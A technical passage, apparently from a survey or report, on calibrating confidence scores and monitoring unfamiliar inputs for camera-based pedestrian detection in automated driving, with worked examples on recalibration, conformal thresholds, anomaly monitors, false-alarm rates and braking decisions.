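Under LaECE, a calibrated score of 0.6 can belong to a box that certainly contains a person but fits loosely, or to a tight box that is right only some of the time. A braking system needs to distinguish these cases, because a person is present in the first even though the box fits loosely. The ordinary definition of correctness suits the braking decision better if the required IoU is low, while LaECE is more useful for a tracker that needs accurate positions.

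### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores without retraining it. They run the detector on labelled images held out from training, mark each detection as correct or wrong, and use the results to fit a function that converts the original scores into corrected ones.

Temperature scaling divides the raw score $z$ by a single fitted number, the temperature $T$, before the sigmoid function turns it into a confidence, so the new confidence is $\sigma(z/T)$. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimises a total penalty, to which a correct detection with new confidence $p$ adds $-\ln p$ and a wrong one adds $-\ln(1-p)$. For the 1,000 detections above, the best $T$ is about 1.9, which changes confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.76, 0.55 and 0.39. The ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.017, but a single number can't fit all three groups, and the lowest group's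 confidence of 0.39 is now above its true frequency of 0.35.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It assumes only that a higher old score should never get a lower new score. The procedure lists the detections from lowest to highest score and writes 1 for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the list never decreases. Five detections with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. On the 1,000 detections, this maps 0.9 to 0.75, 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.3 to 0.35, which brings the ECE to zero on the data used for fitting. With few detections, isotonic regression can fit chance patterns in the sample, as in the five-detection example, where it assigns a probability of 1 based on only two detections.

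Some researchers instead change the training so that the detector learns to give better confidence scores. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), Kuzucu's group found that well-designed corrections applied after training can outperform these methods. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports a consistent result for detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes, where two training-time methods designed for flat images struggled to improve calibration.

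Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, reject confidence as a measure of reliability. They argue that it reflects how well an input fits the function the network has learned, and so can't match the real probability of a correct prediction. Engineers can recalibrate confidence to match that probability for groups of familiar detections, but this doesn't answer the objection for unfamiliar ones.

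### Why a correction fails under fog or in a new city

A correction is based on how often each score was right on one set of images. That frequency can differ on other images even if the detector is no worse at telling people from objects. Suppose that in the calibration city, 100 boxes with a raw score of 0.9 contain 75 people and 25 objects that resemble people, such as statues and posters. A second city has a third as many people on its streets but just as many of these objects. A raw score of 0.9 there covers 25 people and 25 objects, so it is right half the time, but temperature scaling still converts it to 0.76.

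Fog and darkness also change the images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested digit classifiers on a new dataset. They were well calibrated on their original datasets, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1.5 percent, but their ECE rose to 16.2 percent on the new one.

A model can also be underconfident. Taylor and colleagues used 21,831 road images to train a model that estimates the probability that each box from a detector is real. On new images from the same dataset, its ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog images from another dataset, boxes that the model gave a probability of about 9 percent were real 17 percent of the time. Someone willing to accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss would discard boxes with a probability below 9.1 percent. In fog, that cut-off would discard some boxes that should have been kept.

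Even a correction that works in fog does not recover people the detector missed, because neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression adds boxes. Temperature scaling keeps the existing boxes in the same order of confidence, while isotonic regression can make neighbouring scores equal but never reverses their order. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* therefore treats calibration and the share of objects covered by candidate boxes as separate requirements for a detector in a new setting.

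In the 2024 work by Kuzucu's group, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error on street scenes with artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0 percent, but fog still made the detector less accurate. In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues tested a version of Faster R-CNN on driving images from a new dataset. At the chosen thresholds, 13.2 percent of its detections were wrong, but it missed 58.1 percent of the objects, even though an IoU of 0.1 was enough to count as a match. Recalibration would not have helped it find the missed objects, though newer detectors may miss fewer.

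### A temperature that rises with an anomaly score

One remedy for changing conditions is to change the correction while the system runs. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, let the temperature depend on how unusual the current situation looks:

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}.$$

The visual anomaly score $\rho$ is high when a network trained on ordinary images reconstructs the current images badly. The second score, $\delta$, responds to unusual steering and motion. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ set how much effect each score has. If both scores are zero, the method is ordinary temperature scaling.

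The test vehicle was a small model car on an indoor track about 20 metres long. Its network used one camera image to estimate the probability that the car would still be on the track up to 50 frames later. Mao and colleagues fitted the weights on artificially altered data, then tested the method on 22,253 frames with darkness, blur, steering and throttle errors, or processing delays. None of these conditions had been among the alterations.

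Averaged over these four conditions, the ECE was 0.274 without correction, 0.218 with temperature scaling and 0.233 with isotonic regression. The best existing method, which also adjusts the temperature to unfamiliar inputs, reached 0.184, and the new method reached 0.116. Part of the gain came from averaging the network's outputs over each image and eight slightly altered copies of it, which alone reduced the ECE to 0.162. The visual score accounted for the rest, and the motion score added nothing measurable. According to Mao and colleagues, this is because a steering fault soon takes the car off course, where its camera captures unfamiliar views.

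An average error of 0.116 is still large, and on ordinary driving the method's ECE was 0.121. The network also got much worse at distinguishing safe frames from unsafe ones in darkness. It gave a randomly chosen safe frame a higher score than an unsafe one 94 percent of the time on ordinary driving, but only 68 percent in darkness. A correction can make the scores reflect this loss, but it can't restore the network's ability to tell the frames apart.

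It is also unclear how well the idea would work for pedestrian detection, which Mao and colleagues did not test. A higher temperature moves every score towards 0.5, so whether the method leads to more missed pedestrians or more phantom detections depends on the decision threshold. With the temperature of 1.9 from above and an assumed weight of 1, the temperature rises to 5.2 in an image with the highest visual anomaly score. A box with an original score of 0.9 then gets 0.60 instead of 0.76, and a box with 0.3 gets 0.46 instead of 0.39. If the threshold is 0.7, the system discards the first box, which it would normally keep. If the threshold is 0.448, the system keeps the second box, which it would normally discard. Even a spot of empty road with an original score of 0.001 gets 0.21.

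### Measuring misses where braking matters

Since calibration measures leave out missed people, a pedestrian detector also needs a direct measure of its misses. For years, researchers ranked pedestrian detectors by the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over nine decision thresholds at which the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues found two faults in this evaluation. The usual test set was dominated by small figures in the background and sometimes excluded people standing right in front of the car. The measure also penalised a second box on a real pedestrian as heavily as a box on empty road.

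They therefore defined a foreground group of clearly visible people close enough to matter for emergency braking. At 30 km/h, they calculated that a car needs 22 metres on a slippery road, including a safety margin. In the images they used, a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high, so the foreground contains everyone at least that tall in the image. They also separated badly placed boxes from ghost detections, which have nothing to do with any pedestrian. Their filtered log-average miss rate is

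$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \ln \text{MR}_F(c)\right),$$

where $\text{MR}_F(c)$ is the share of foreground pedestrians that the detector misses at threshold $c$. In the version that counts only ghost detections, $C$ contains the nine thresholds that give between 0.01 and 1 of them per image. The formula is a geometric mean, so miss rates of 1 percent and 4 percent average to 2 percent.

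Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 of each of four designs. On the traditional measure, the best detector of one design beat the best of another by 8.8 to 10.9 percent. For foreground pedestrians and ghost detections, the two designs averaged 1.6 and 1.9 percent, with widely overlapping margins of error. Much of the apparent advantage came from people too far away to matter for braking at the speed considered.

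They also derived an upper bound for the decision threshold, which is the highest threshold at which the foreground miss rate is still at its minimum. Raising the threshold further makes the detector miss more people in front of the car. Lowering it can't cause new foreground misses but can add ghost detections. The bound was 0.08 for one detector and 0.24 for another, and it varied greatly even between detectors of the same design, so engineers have to determine it again after every training run. At this bound, even the best detector produced 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about one every two frames.

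Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. The highest foreground miss rate was 0.29 percent, or one person out of 348. The other 37 detectors missed nobody, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a detector that misses 0.9 percent of such people in the long run still has about a 4 percent chance of finding all 348. Feifel and colleagues also chose the bound using the same images they used to count the misses.

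### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues set thresholds with conformal risk control, a method that limits the average share of missed objects. Given $n$ labelled images from one kind of weather, it picks the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

$\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per image at threshold $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable share. The extra term is a safety margin for small samples. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the detector may miss on average at most 19.2 percent of the objects per image with 100 images and at most 12 percent with ten, while with three images no threshold meets the condition.

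Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate on held-out images between 18.8 and 19.4 percent. A single threshold for all four had a miss rate of 25.1 percent in fog and exceeded the limit in 98 percent of 200 random splits of the images. But separate thresholds require a system that can identify the weather, and the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog. Separate thresholds also can't make the miss rate arbitrarily low, because between 11 and 18 percent of objects got no usable box even at a score of 0.001.

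A limit of 20 percent would be far too high for pedestrians in front of a car. The limit also applies to an average over images and all object types, so a detector could meet it while finding nearly every car and missing most people.

### Which guarantees need familiar data

The guarantee of conformal risk control holds if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from one pool. Taylor and colleagues' test met this condition because they randomly split the images of each kind of weather into a calibration half and a test half. The condition fails when a car drives into fog in a new town. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how much the new images differ from the calibration images, which nobody knows in practice.

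Temperature scaling and isotonic regression do not provide such a limit on misses, and how well they match scores to frequencies also depends on familiar data. Both methods preserve the order of scores for any image, familiar or not, because this follows from the arithmetic.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens when a threshold is used in new conditions. They studied the detection of cars rather than pedestrians, using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They used a method called Learn then Test to choose thresholds that, with 95 percent probability, keep the average share of wrong detections per frame below a limit. This guarantee holds only if the samples are independent and come from one set of conditions.

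One threshold on the average confidence of four networks was set so that at most 10 percent of accepted detections would be wrong. Averaged over frames, 9 percent were wrong in clear weather and 17 percent in rain. The networks' confidence separated right from wrong detections about as well in rain as in clear weather, but wrong detections were more common in rain, much as statues and posters were more common in the second city. The rain and clear-weather recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

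Patel and Jung's stricter analysis shows how little such data can prove. Frames from one recording are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars, so they don't count as independent evidence. Counting each recording once, the minimum number needed to show that an error rate is below $\alpha$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. For a limit of 1 percent and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 299 recordings without a single error. The validation set of nuScenes, one of the two driving datasets they used, has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. Counted this way, the data could neither confirm nor refute any of the limits of 1 percent or less.

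Patel and Jung's 1 percent limit also applied only to false alarms, and a system can meet such a limit by rejecting almost everything. When they treated frames as independent, the transferred thresholds that met the limit kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections.

The same minimum applies to a limit on missed pedestrians. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of pedestrians in fog would take at least 299 independent fog recordings with no miss, and night fog would need a separate set. Engineers can collect those recordings if they are willing to pay for them. To test the detector on people who look unlike anyone in the training data, engineers would first need a way to draw a representative sample, but a random sample of ordinary traffic contains very few such people.

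## Can the system notice that what it sees is unfamiliar?

Corrected confidence scores are reliable only on inputs like those used to fit the correction, so a car needs another way to tell when an input is different. A runtime monitor built for this computes an anomaly score, which should be high for unfamiliar input, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some monitors score the whole frame, while others score each detected box or each pixel.

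A box monitor can warn that something labelled "pedestrian" looks unlike the pedestrians in the training data, but it can't examine a person for whom the detector reported no box. A frame monitor can flag an image in which the detector missed someone, but only a pixel monitor can show where that person is. Both can still fail, because a distant person hardly changes the frame as a whole, and a network may confidently label the person's pixels as road.

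A detection that triggers an alarm can still be correct, so a system that deletes detections flagged as unfamiliar would miss people such as the pedestrian in a carnival costume.

### Two measures of a monitor

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A monitor that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

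AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a car has to use one. A second measure, FPR95, uses the threshold at which the monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and gives the share of familiar inputs that also trigger an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, defines it this way. Many papers on object detection use the same abbreviation for the reverse. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar inputs trigger an alarm and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger none. This version is easier to apply because engineers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples.

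A detector can have a high AUROC on either version and still perform poorly. If the anomaly scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs also raises false alarms on 25 percent of familiar ones. Reducing the false alarms to 5 percent at the same detection rate requires an AUROC of 0.99.

### Scores from the detector's output

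The least demanding monitor raises an alarm when the highest softmax score is low. It needs almost no computation, but it fails whenever the detector is confidently wrong.

The energy score uses the raw scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$E = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}.$$

Raw scores of 11, 7 and 7 give the same softmax score as 1, −3 and −3, but their energies are −11.04 and −1.04 respectively. The second input's higher energy marks it as less familiar. The energy score takes about as little computation as the softmax score. It fails where raw scores grow with distance from the training data, as they can in the networks that Hein and colleagues analysed. A very strange input then looks more familiar than an ordinary one. The energy score also adds no information in a detector with a single class, such as SMIRK's, because there is only one raw score.

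### Distances between features

Other monitors use features, which are the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from the image. Engineers run the detector on training images and record the average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together. For a new feature vector $z$, the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

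$$d_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu_c)}.$$

The anomaly score is the smallest distance to any class. Dividing by the covariance accounts for the normal spread of the features. If two independent features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, a deviation of 3 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A related method, nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the closest training features, but storing those features takes more memory.

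Results depend heavily on which layer supplies the features. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) argue in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that a detector's last layers need not preserve what sets an unknown object apart, because they serve only to recognise the known classes. Their monitor, PLUM, uses the layer just before these. It averages each of the 2,048 features over the box, scales the result to unit length and computes the Mahalanobis distance. The detector has already calculated these features, so PLUM doesn't need to run the network again.

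PLUM also compares each box only with familiar boxes of similar size that touch the image border in the same way. Lee and colleagues justify this with an invented example in which the average distance is 10 for familiar small boxes and 0 for familiar large ones. Unfamiliar boxes average 2 higher in each group, and the standard deviation is always 1. A single threshold gives an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.92 for separate thresholds, because familiar small boxes have larger distances than unfamiliar large ones.

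The final score is a rank. If $n$ familiar reference boxes of the same kind have familiarity scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, a new box with score $S$ gets

$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n+1}.$$

PLUM raises an alarm when $u$ is below a threshold, for example 0.05. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, and PLUM gave the box a rank of 0.002. With a threshold of 0.05, at most 5 percent of familiar boxes in each group trigger an alarm if the reference boxes and the new box are exchangeable. On BDD100K, the set of driving images with ten labels, a single threshold for all boxes produced false-alarm rates between 0 and 36.6 percent depending on the group, while PLUM's rates stayed between 2.6 and 5.8 percent. Groups matter for pedestrians because distant people produce small boxes, and people entering from the side produce boxes cut off by the image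 border.

Lee and colleagues tested several monitors on a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K. The unfamiliar objects came from two collections of general photographs, COCO and OpenImages. In the table, "accepted" is the share of unfamiliar boxes that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95 percent of familiar boxes.

| Monitor | AUROC, COCO | Accepted, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | Accepted, OpenImages |
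|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.759 | 81% | 0.771 | 79% |
| Energy score | 0.775 | 60% | 0.792 | 56% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.881 | 57% | 0.871 | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.901 | 43% | 0.908 | 39% |
| VOS (artificial outliers) | 0.865 | 46% | 0.887 | 37% |
| PLUM | 0.951 | 24% | 0.975 | 14% |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance does reasonably well here, but when the detector had been trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the method accepted about 97 percent of the unfamiliar boxes as familiar. So a good result on one dataset is little reason to trust the method on another.

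None of these results concern unfamiliar people. The unfamiliar images that Lee and colleagues used contained no objects from the detector's ten classes, and so no pedestrians. The test shows how well a monitor recognises that a giraffe is not a horse, but a person in a costume may be much harder to tell from ordinary pedestrians. The photographs also come from different sources than the driving images, so a monitor could score well by recognising the photographic style. Lee and colleagues checked for this by applying PLUM to empty patches of background. On these patches, its AUROC was within 0.06 of chance for BDD100K, as it should be, but reached 0.735 in one of the PASCAL-VOC tests.

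### Reconstruction, repeated runs and artificial outliers

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it on ordinary driving images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt image. Mao and colleagues' visual anomaly score and SMIRK's monitor both work this way. Training needs no labels, but the car has to run a second network.

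An autoencoder can fail by rebuilding an unfamiliar object well, or by rebuilding a familiar but finely detailed one badly. A monitor that averages the error over the whole frame can also miss small objects. A person 30 pixels wide and 80 high fills 0.66 percent of a frame from SMIRK's camera. If the error on those pixels is ten times the normal error, the average for the frame rises by only 6 percent. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in the driving simulator CARLA in which two other methods worked better than an autoencoder.

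An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and uses their disagreement as the anomaly score. Dropout sampling does something similar with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, repeated runs on the same image give different scores. Five runs that score a box 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.35 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.28, whereas five runs that all score it about 0.6 have a similar mean but little disagreement. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, suggests that dropout sampling could also replace fault injection, in which testers corrupt values in a program to see how it responds.

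The drawback of these methods is the number of runs they need. At ten frames a second, five runs per frame mean fifty runs a second, and an ensemble also has to store every network. Henne and colleagues describe an alternative that treats random noise in the network as measurement error and calculates its effect on the output in a single run, with results comparable to dropout sampling. All these methods miss an error that every run makes. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcuts, and if all of them treat a crouching person as background, their outputs agree and the error goes undetected.

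Engineers can also train the detector itself to recognise artificial outliers. VOS creates them by sampling feature vectors from the sparse edges of each known class and trains the network to separate them from real objects. The monitor then needs little computation to run, but engineers have to retrain the detector, and it learns only about the kinds of outlier they create. For example, Hein and colleagues' training on noise did not reduce their network's confidence on images of classrooms. In the table, VOS also did worse on COCO objects than the nearest-neighbour method, which needs no retraining. According to Lee and colleagues, another group found that VOS's advantage largely disappears when the familiar and unfamiliar objects come from the same collection of photographs. If the artificial outliers resemble people in unusual clothing, the training could also make the detector worse at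 finding such pedestrians.

### Foundation models as a second opinion

Foundation models are large networks trained on very broad data, including far more kinds of image than a pedestrian detector is trained on. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes them as monitors because they might detect unforeseen changes without prior examples of unfamiliar input.

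Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use one to predict missed people directly. Their monitor judges a whole frame. It takes features from the detector, YOLOv8, and from DINO, a foundation model that learned from images without labels, and converts each set into a list of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert\, \lVert e_2 \rVert}.$$

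Training raises $s$ for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers $s$ for images in which it missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a cosine near zero, so a cosine above the threshold of 0.843 is extremely unlikely by chance. An input unfamiliar to both networks should therefore trigger an alarm by default.

The test used 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO containing 10,777 people, of whom the detector found 64.3 percent. The threshold was set so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of the images in which the detector missed nobody. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5 percent of the people. The monitor's AUROC was 0.929. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar input scored between 0.525 and 0.543 on the same task, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues expected this because a detector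 also misses people in familiar images, such as when they are small or half hidden.

That comparison favors the new monitor, because only it was trained on examples of the detector's failures. A simpler network trained on the same examples but using only DINO's features raised the share of people found to 69.1 percent. A version with both sets of features and an ordinary output in place of the angle reached 83.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from combining the features. Replacing DINO with CLIP or SigLIP, two vision-language models trained to match images with text, made little difference.

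Part of the monitor's success may also come from recognising crowds. The training label marks an image as unsafe if the detector missed even one person. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds everyone in 90 percent of images with one person but in only 35 percent of those with ten. A monitor that rejects crowded images would therefore score well even if it could not recognise unfamiliar people.

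The monitor was considerably less effective on unfamiliar images. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Averaged over six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the share rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both familiar and new kinds of image, which contradicts its own results. Bad weather matters far more for driving than cartoons do, and the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the bad-weather images that the monitor accepted.

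Running DINO alongside the detector takes a lot of computation. The version used has 86 million parameters, more than eleven times as many as SMIRK's whole detector. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they suggest running the check only every few frames.

### Rejecting pixels in other cities

Henriksson and colleagues tested a pixel monitor on three networks that assign each pixel of an image to one of 19 classes. The networks were trained on street scenes from Cityscapes and applied to real driving images from three other datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-east Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel. For each pixel, the monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and the typical output for correctly labelled pixels of the same class, and rejects the pixel if that distance is too large.

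Rejecting more pixels should leave fewer errors among the rest. Henriksson and colleagues measured these errors as risk, which is 1 minus the IoU between predicted and labelled areas. They called the share of pixels that remain coverage. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15 percent with a coverage of at least 50 percent.

All three networks met the requirement on new images from Cityscapes, keeping at least 98 percent of the pixels. On the KITTI-360 validation images, two networks passed, keeping 86 and 93 percent, and the third narrowly failed at 46 percent. None passed on A2D2 or BDD100K. To reach a risk of 15 percent on BDD100K, the monitor had to reject more than 99 percent of the pixels. With half the pixels kept, the best network's risk on BDD100K was 28.6 percent, compared with about 43 percent before any rejection.

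The monitor therefore does reduce risk in new places, but on BDD100K the trade-off would be unacceptable in any car. These figures are also optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold over each image's own range of distances, which they call infeasible during driving. For one network, a stricter threshold increased the risk on several datasets. The datasets also differ in camera position and labelling rules, so the results don't isolate the effect of a new city.

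One reason to expect weak results from this monitor is that it measures distance between softmax outputs, so it can't distinguish inputs that differ only in the overall level of their raw scores. Coverage is also a poor measure of how well a monitor handles pedestrians. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high occupies less than 1 percent of a KITTI-360 image, so a monitor could reject every pixel of that pedestrian and still have 99 percent coverage. Henriksson and colleagues stress that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the hazard, and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution.

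### A frame monitor in simulated towns

Chen and Wang (2025) tried a simpler distance on whole frames from CARLA in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*. They trained YOLOv5s, the detector that SMIRK uses, on 32,608 of these frames and measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between a frame's features and the centre of the training features. The monitor uses the detector's features, so it adds little computation.

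Ordinary images from one simulated town, Town10, had distances of about 180 to 200. Images from other towns ranged from 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs from 260 to 280. Chen and Wang also added more than 20 levels of noise to imitate dust and stains on the lens, which Tesla's degradation detection is also meant to notice. More noise increased the distance and reduced the overlap (IoU) between detected and real objects, so the distance is a plausible warning sign for damaged images.

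Chen and Wang's test of the monitor itself is much weaker. They chose a threshold of about 240 and applied the method to noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the flagged images raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354. In the thesis, they present this as a 24.6 percent improvement, but an IoU of 0.035 means the detector still found almost nothing. They report no AUROC or false-alarm rate, and a threshold of 240 would reject many ordinary images from the other towns.

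The design also stops a flagged frame before it reaches the layers that produce bounding boxes. This prevents false detections in meaningless images. But if a frame is flagged because it shows a person in strange clothing, the car loses every detection in it, including those of ordinary pedestrians nearby.

### 3,600 false alarms an hour

A monitor that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar people and raises false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary frames would be almost useless by itself on the road, even though it would outperform most of those above. A camera that delivers 20 frames a second produces 72,000 an hour, so the monitor would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 100,000 contains an unfamiliar person, the monitor would catch an average of 0.68 such frames an hour, and only about one in 5,300 of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm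 rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about one frame in 105,000.

A box monitor with the same error rate can make more errors per frame because it checks each box separately. With ten familiar boxes per frame and independent errors, at least one box triggers a false alarm in 40 percent of frames.

Combining frames can help a great deal if the errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the system divides the video into groups of five frames and reacts only if the monitor flags at least four of them. It then reacts to 97.7 percent of groups with an unfamiliar person in every frame and to only 0.003 percent of ordinary groups, or one false alarm every 2.3 hours. Collecting five frames takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 5 metres.

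But errors in video are rarely independent. A statue or a dirty lens that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next. If every false alarm lasts 2 seconds, the 3,600 flagged frames form 90 episodes an hour, and requiring four flagged frames out of five removes none of them. If encounters with unfamiliar people also last 2 seconds, one occurs about every 56 hours, and 5,000 false episodes occur in the same time. With independent errors, there would be only 24 false alarms per encounter. The ratio in real driving is presumably somewhere in between. Lee and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over video frames but have not tested it.

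The system can also ignore alarms outside the car's path if the monitor scores individual boxes or pixels and can therefore locate the anomaly. If a tenth of the false episodes lie in the path, 9 an hour remain. The share of alarms that are real rises only if a larger fraction of unfamiliar people than of false alarms is in the path, which may not be the case because most people are on the pavement. SMIRK restricts alarms further by running its monitor only after the radar has predicted a collision and the detector has reported a pedestrian, so the monitor never examines a person the detector has missed.

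The further ahead in time the system looks, the wider the path it has to monitor. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers 6 metres in 2 seconds, so a system that looks 2 seconds ahead has to monitor 6 metres on either side of the car. On many city streets, that area includes the pavement, with its statues, posters and shop displays.

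## How does a wrong confidence score become a wrong braking decision?

If a person crouching in the road gets a confidence score of 0.38 in every frame, below SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, SMIRK leaves the person off the list of objects that every later step uses. At a score of 0.45, the person's box would stay on the list, and many systems would then treat it like a box scored 0.99. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) describes this as the usual practice of motion planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed.

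A tracker then has to confirm the person over several frames, and the system may combine the result with radar. After that it predicts whether the car and the person will collide. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) sets out these last steps for a simple emergency brake. For each pedestrian it predicts a range of possible future positions and calculates what fraction of them overlap the car's own future positions. If that fraction exceeds 0.5, it computes

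$$\text{risk} = \min\left(\frac{\text{time to brake}}{\text{time to collision}},\ 1\right)$$

and makes an emergency stop if the risk exceeds 0.99. If the time to brake is the time a full stop takes, a car at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 1.74 seconds, so it triggers about 24 metres before a person standing in its path.

This rule doesn't use the detector's score, which was used earlier to decide whether the person is on the list. A badly placed box can still change the outcome, because it shifts the person's estimated position. If the shift lowers the overlapping fraction from 0.55 to 0.45, the car doesn't brake.

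### Three detections in five frames

Suppose a tracker confirms a person once the detector has found them in at least three of five frames, and that it finds them in 90 percent of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of too few detections is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{5-k} = 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9 percent. If the detector instead finds some people in every frame and others in none, the tracker misses 10 percent, and the extra frames have gained nothing. Real detectors are somewhere in between, but an unfamiliar person is likely to be near the bad end, since their clothing or posture is the same in all five frames.

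Phantom detections follow the same pattern as a monitor's false alarms. If phantoms appear in 1 percent of frames and the errors are independent, the confirmation rule accepts a phantom in about one of every 100,000 groups of five frames. The rule gives no protection against a phantom that persists from frame to frame.

SMIRK's requirements show how much depends on this assumption. Borg and colleagues allow the detector to miss 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but they also require that 99 percent of five-frame sequences have at most one miss. If misses were independent, a 7 percent miss rate would meet that limit in only 95.8 percent of sequences. Reaching 99 percent would require a miss rate of about 3.3 percent with independent misses, or 1 percent if the detector missed a person in either all five frames or none.

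*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception, uses a separate formula to get from errors in single frames to errors in sequences of frames. The formula changes with the driving conditions because rain, for example, can disturb many frames in a row.

One detector can be much more dangerous than another with the same miss rate. A detector that misses a person for 0.1 seconds in every second has a miss rate of 10 percent, and so does one that misses them for 2 seconds in every 20. At 50 km/h, the car covers 1.4 metres during the short gap and 28 metres during the long one. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simulation to study this difference. They randomly removed objects from the list they fed to the driving software Apollo, and set the share of frames with a detection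 separately from the average length of the gaps. They argue that losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error, which the usual accuracy metrics measure.

Checks on whether an object moves plausibly also work best against brief errors. In one test in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), they caught more than 95 percent of brief position errors above 0.4 metres. They caught fewer as the errors became more frequent and so lasted several frames.

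### Three empty frames

Many trackers keep a probability that each object exists and update it after every frame. Suppose the tracker gives even odds that a person is in the road, and assumes that the detector misses a real person in 5 percent of frames and reports a phantom in 1 percent. After three frames without a detection, the probability of a person is

$$\frac{0.05^3}{0.05^3 + 0.99^3} = 0.00013,$$

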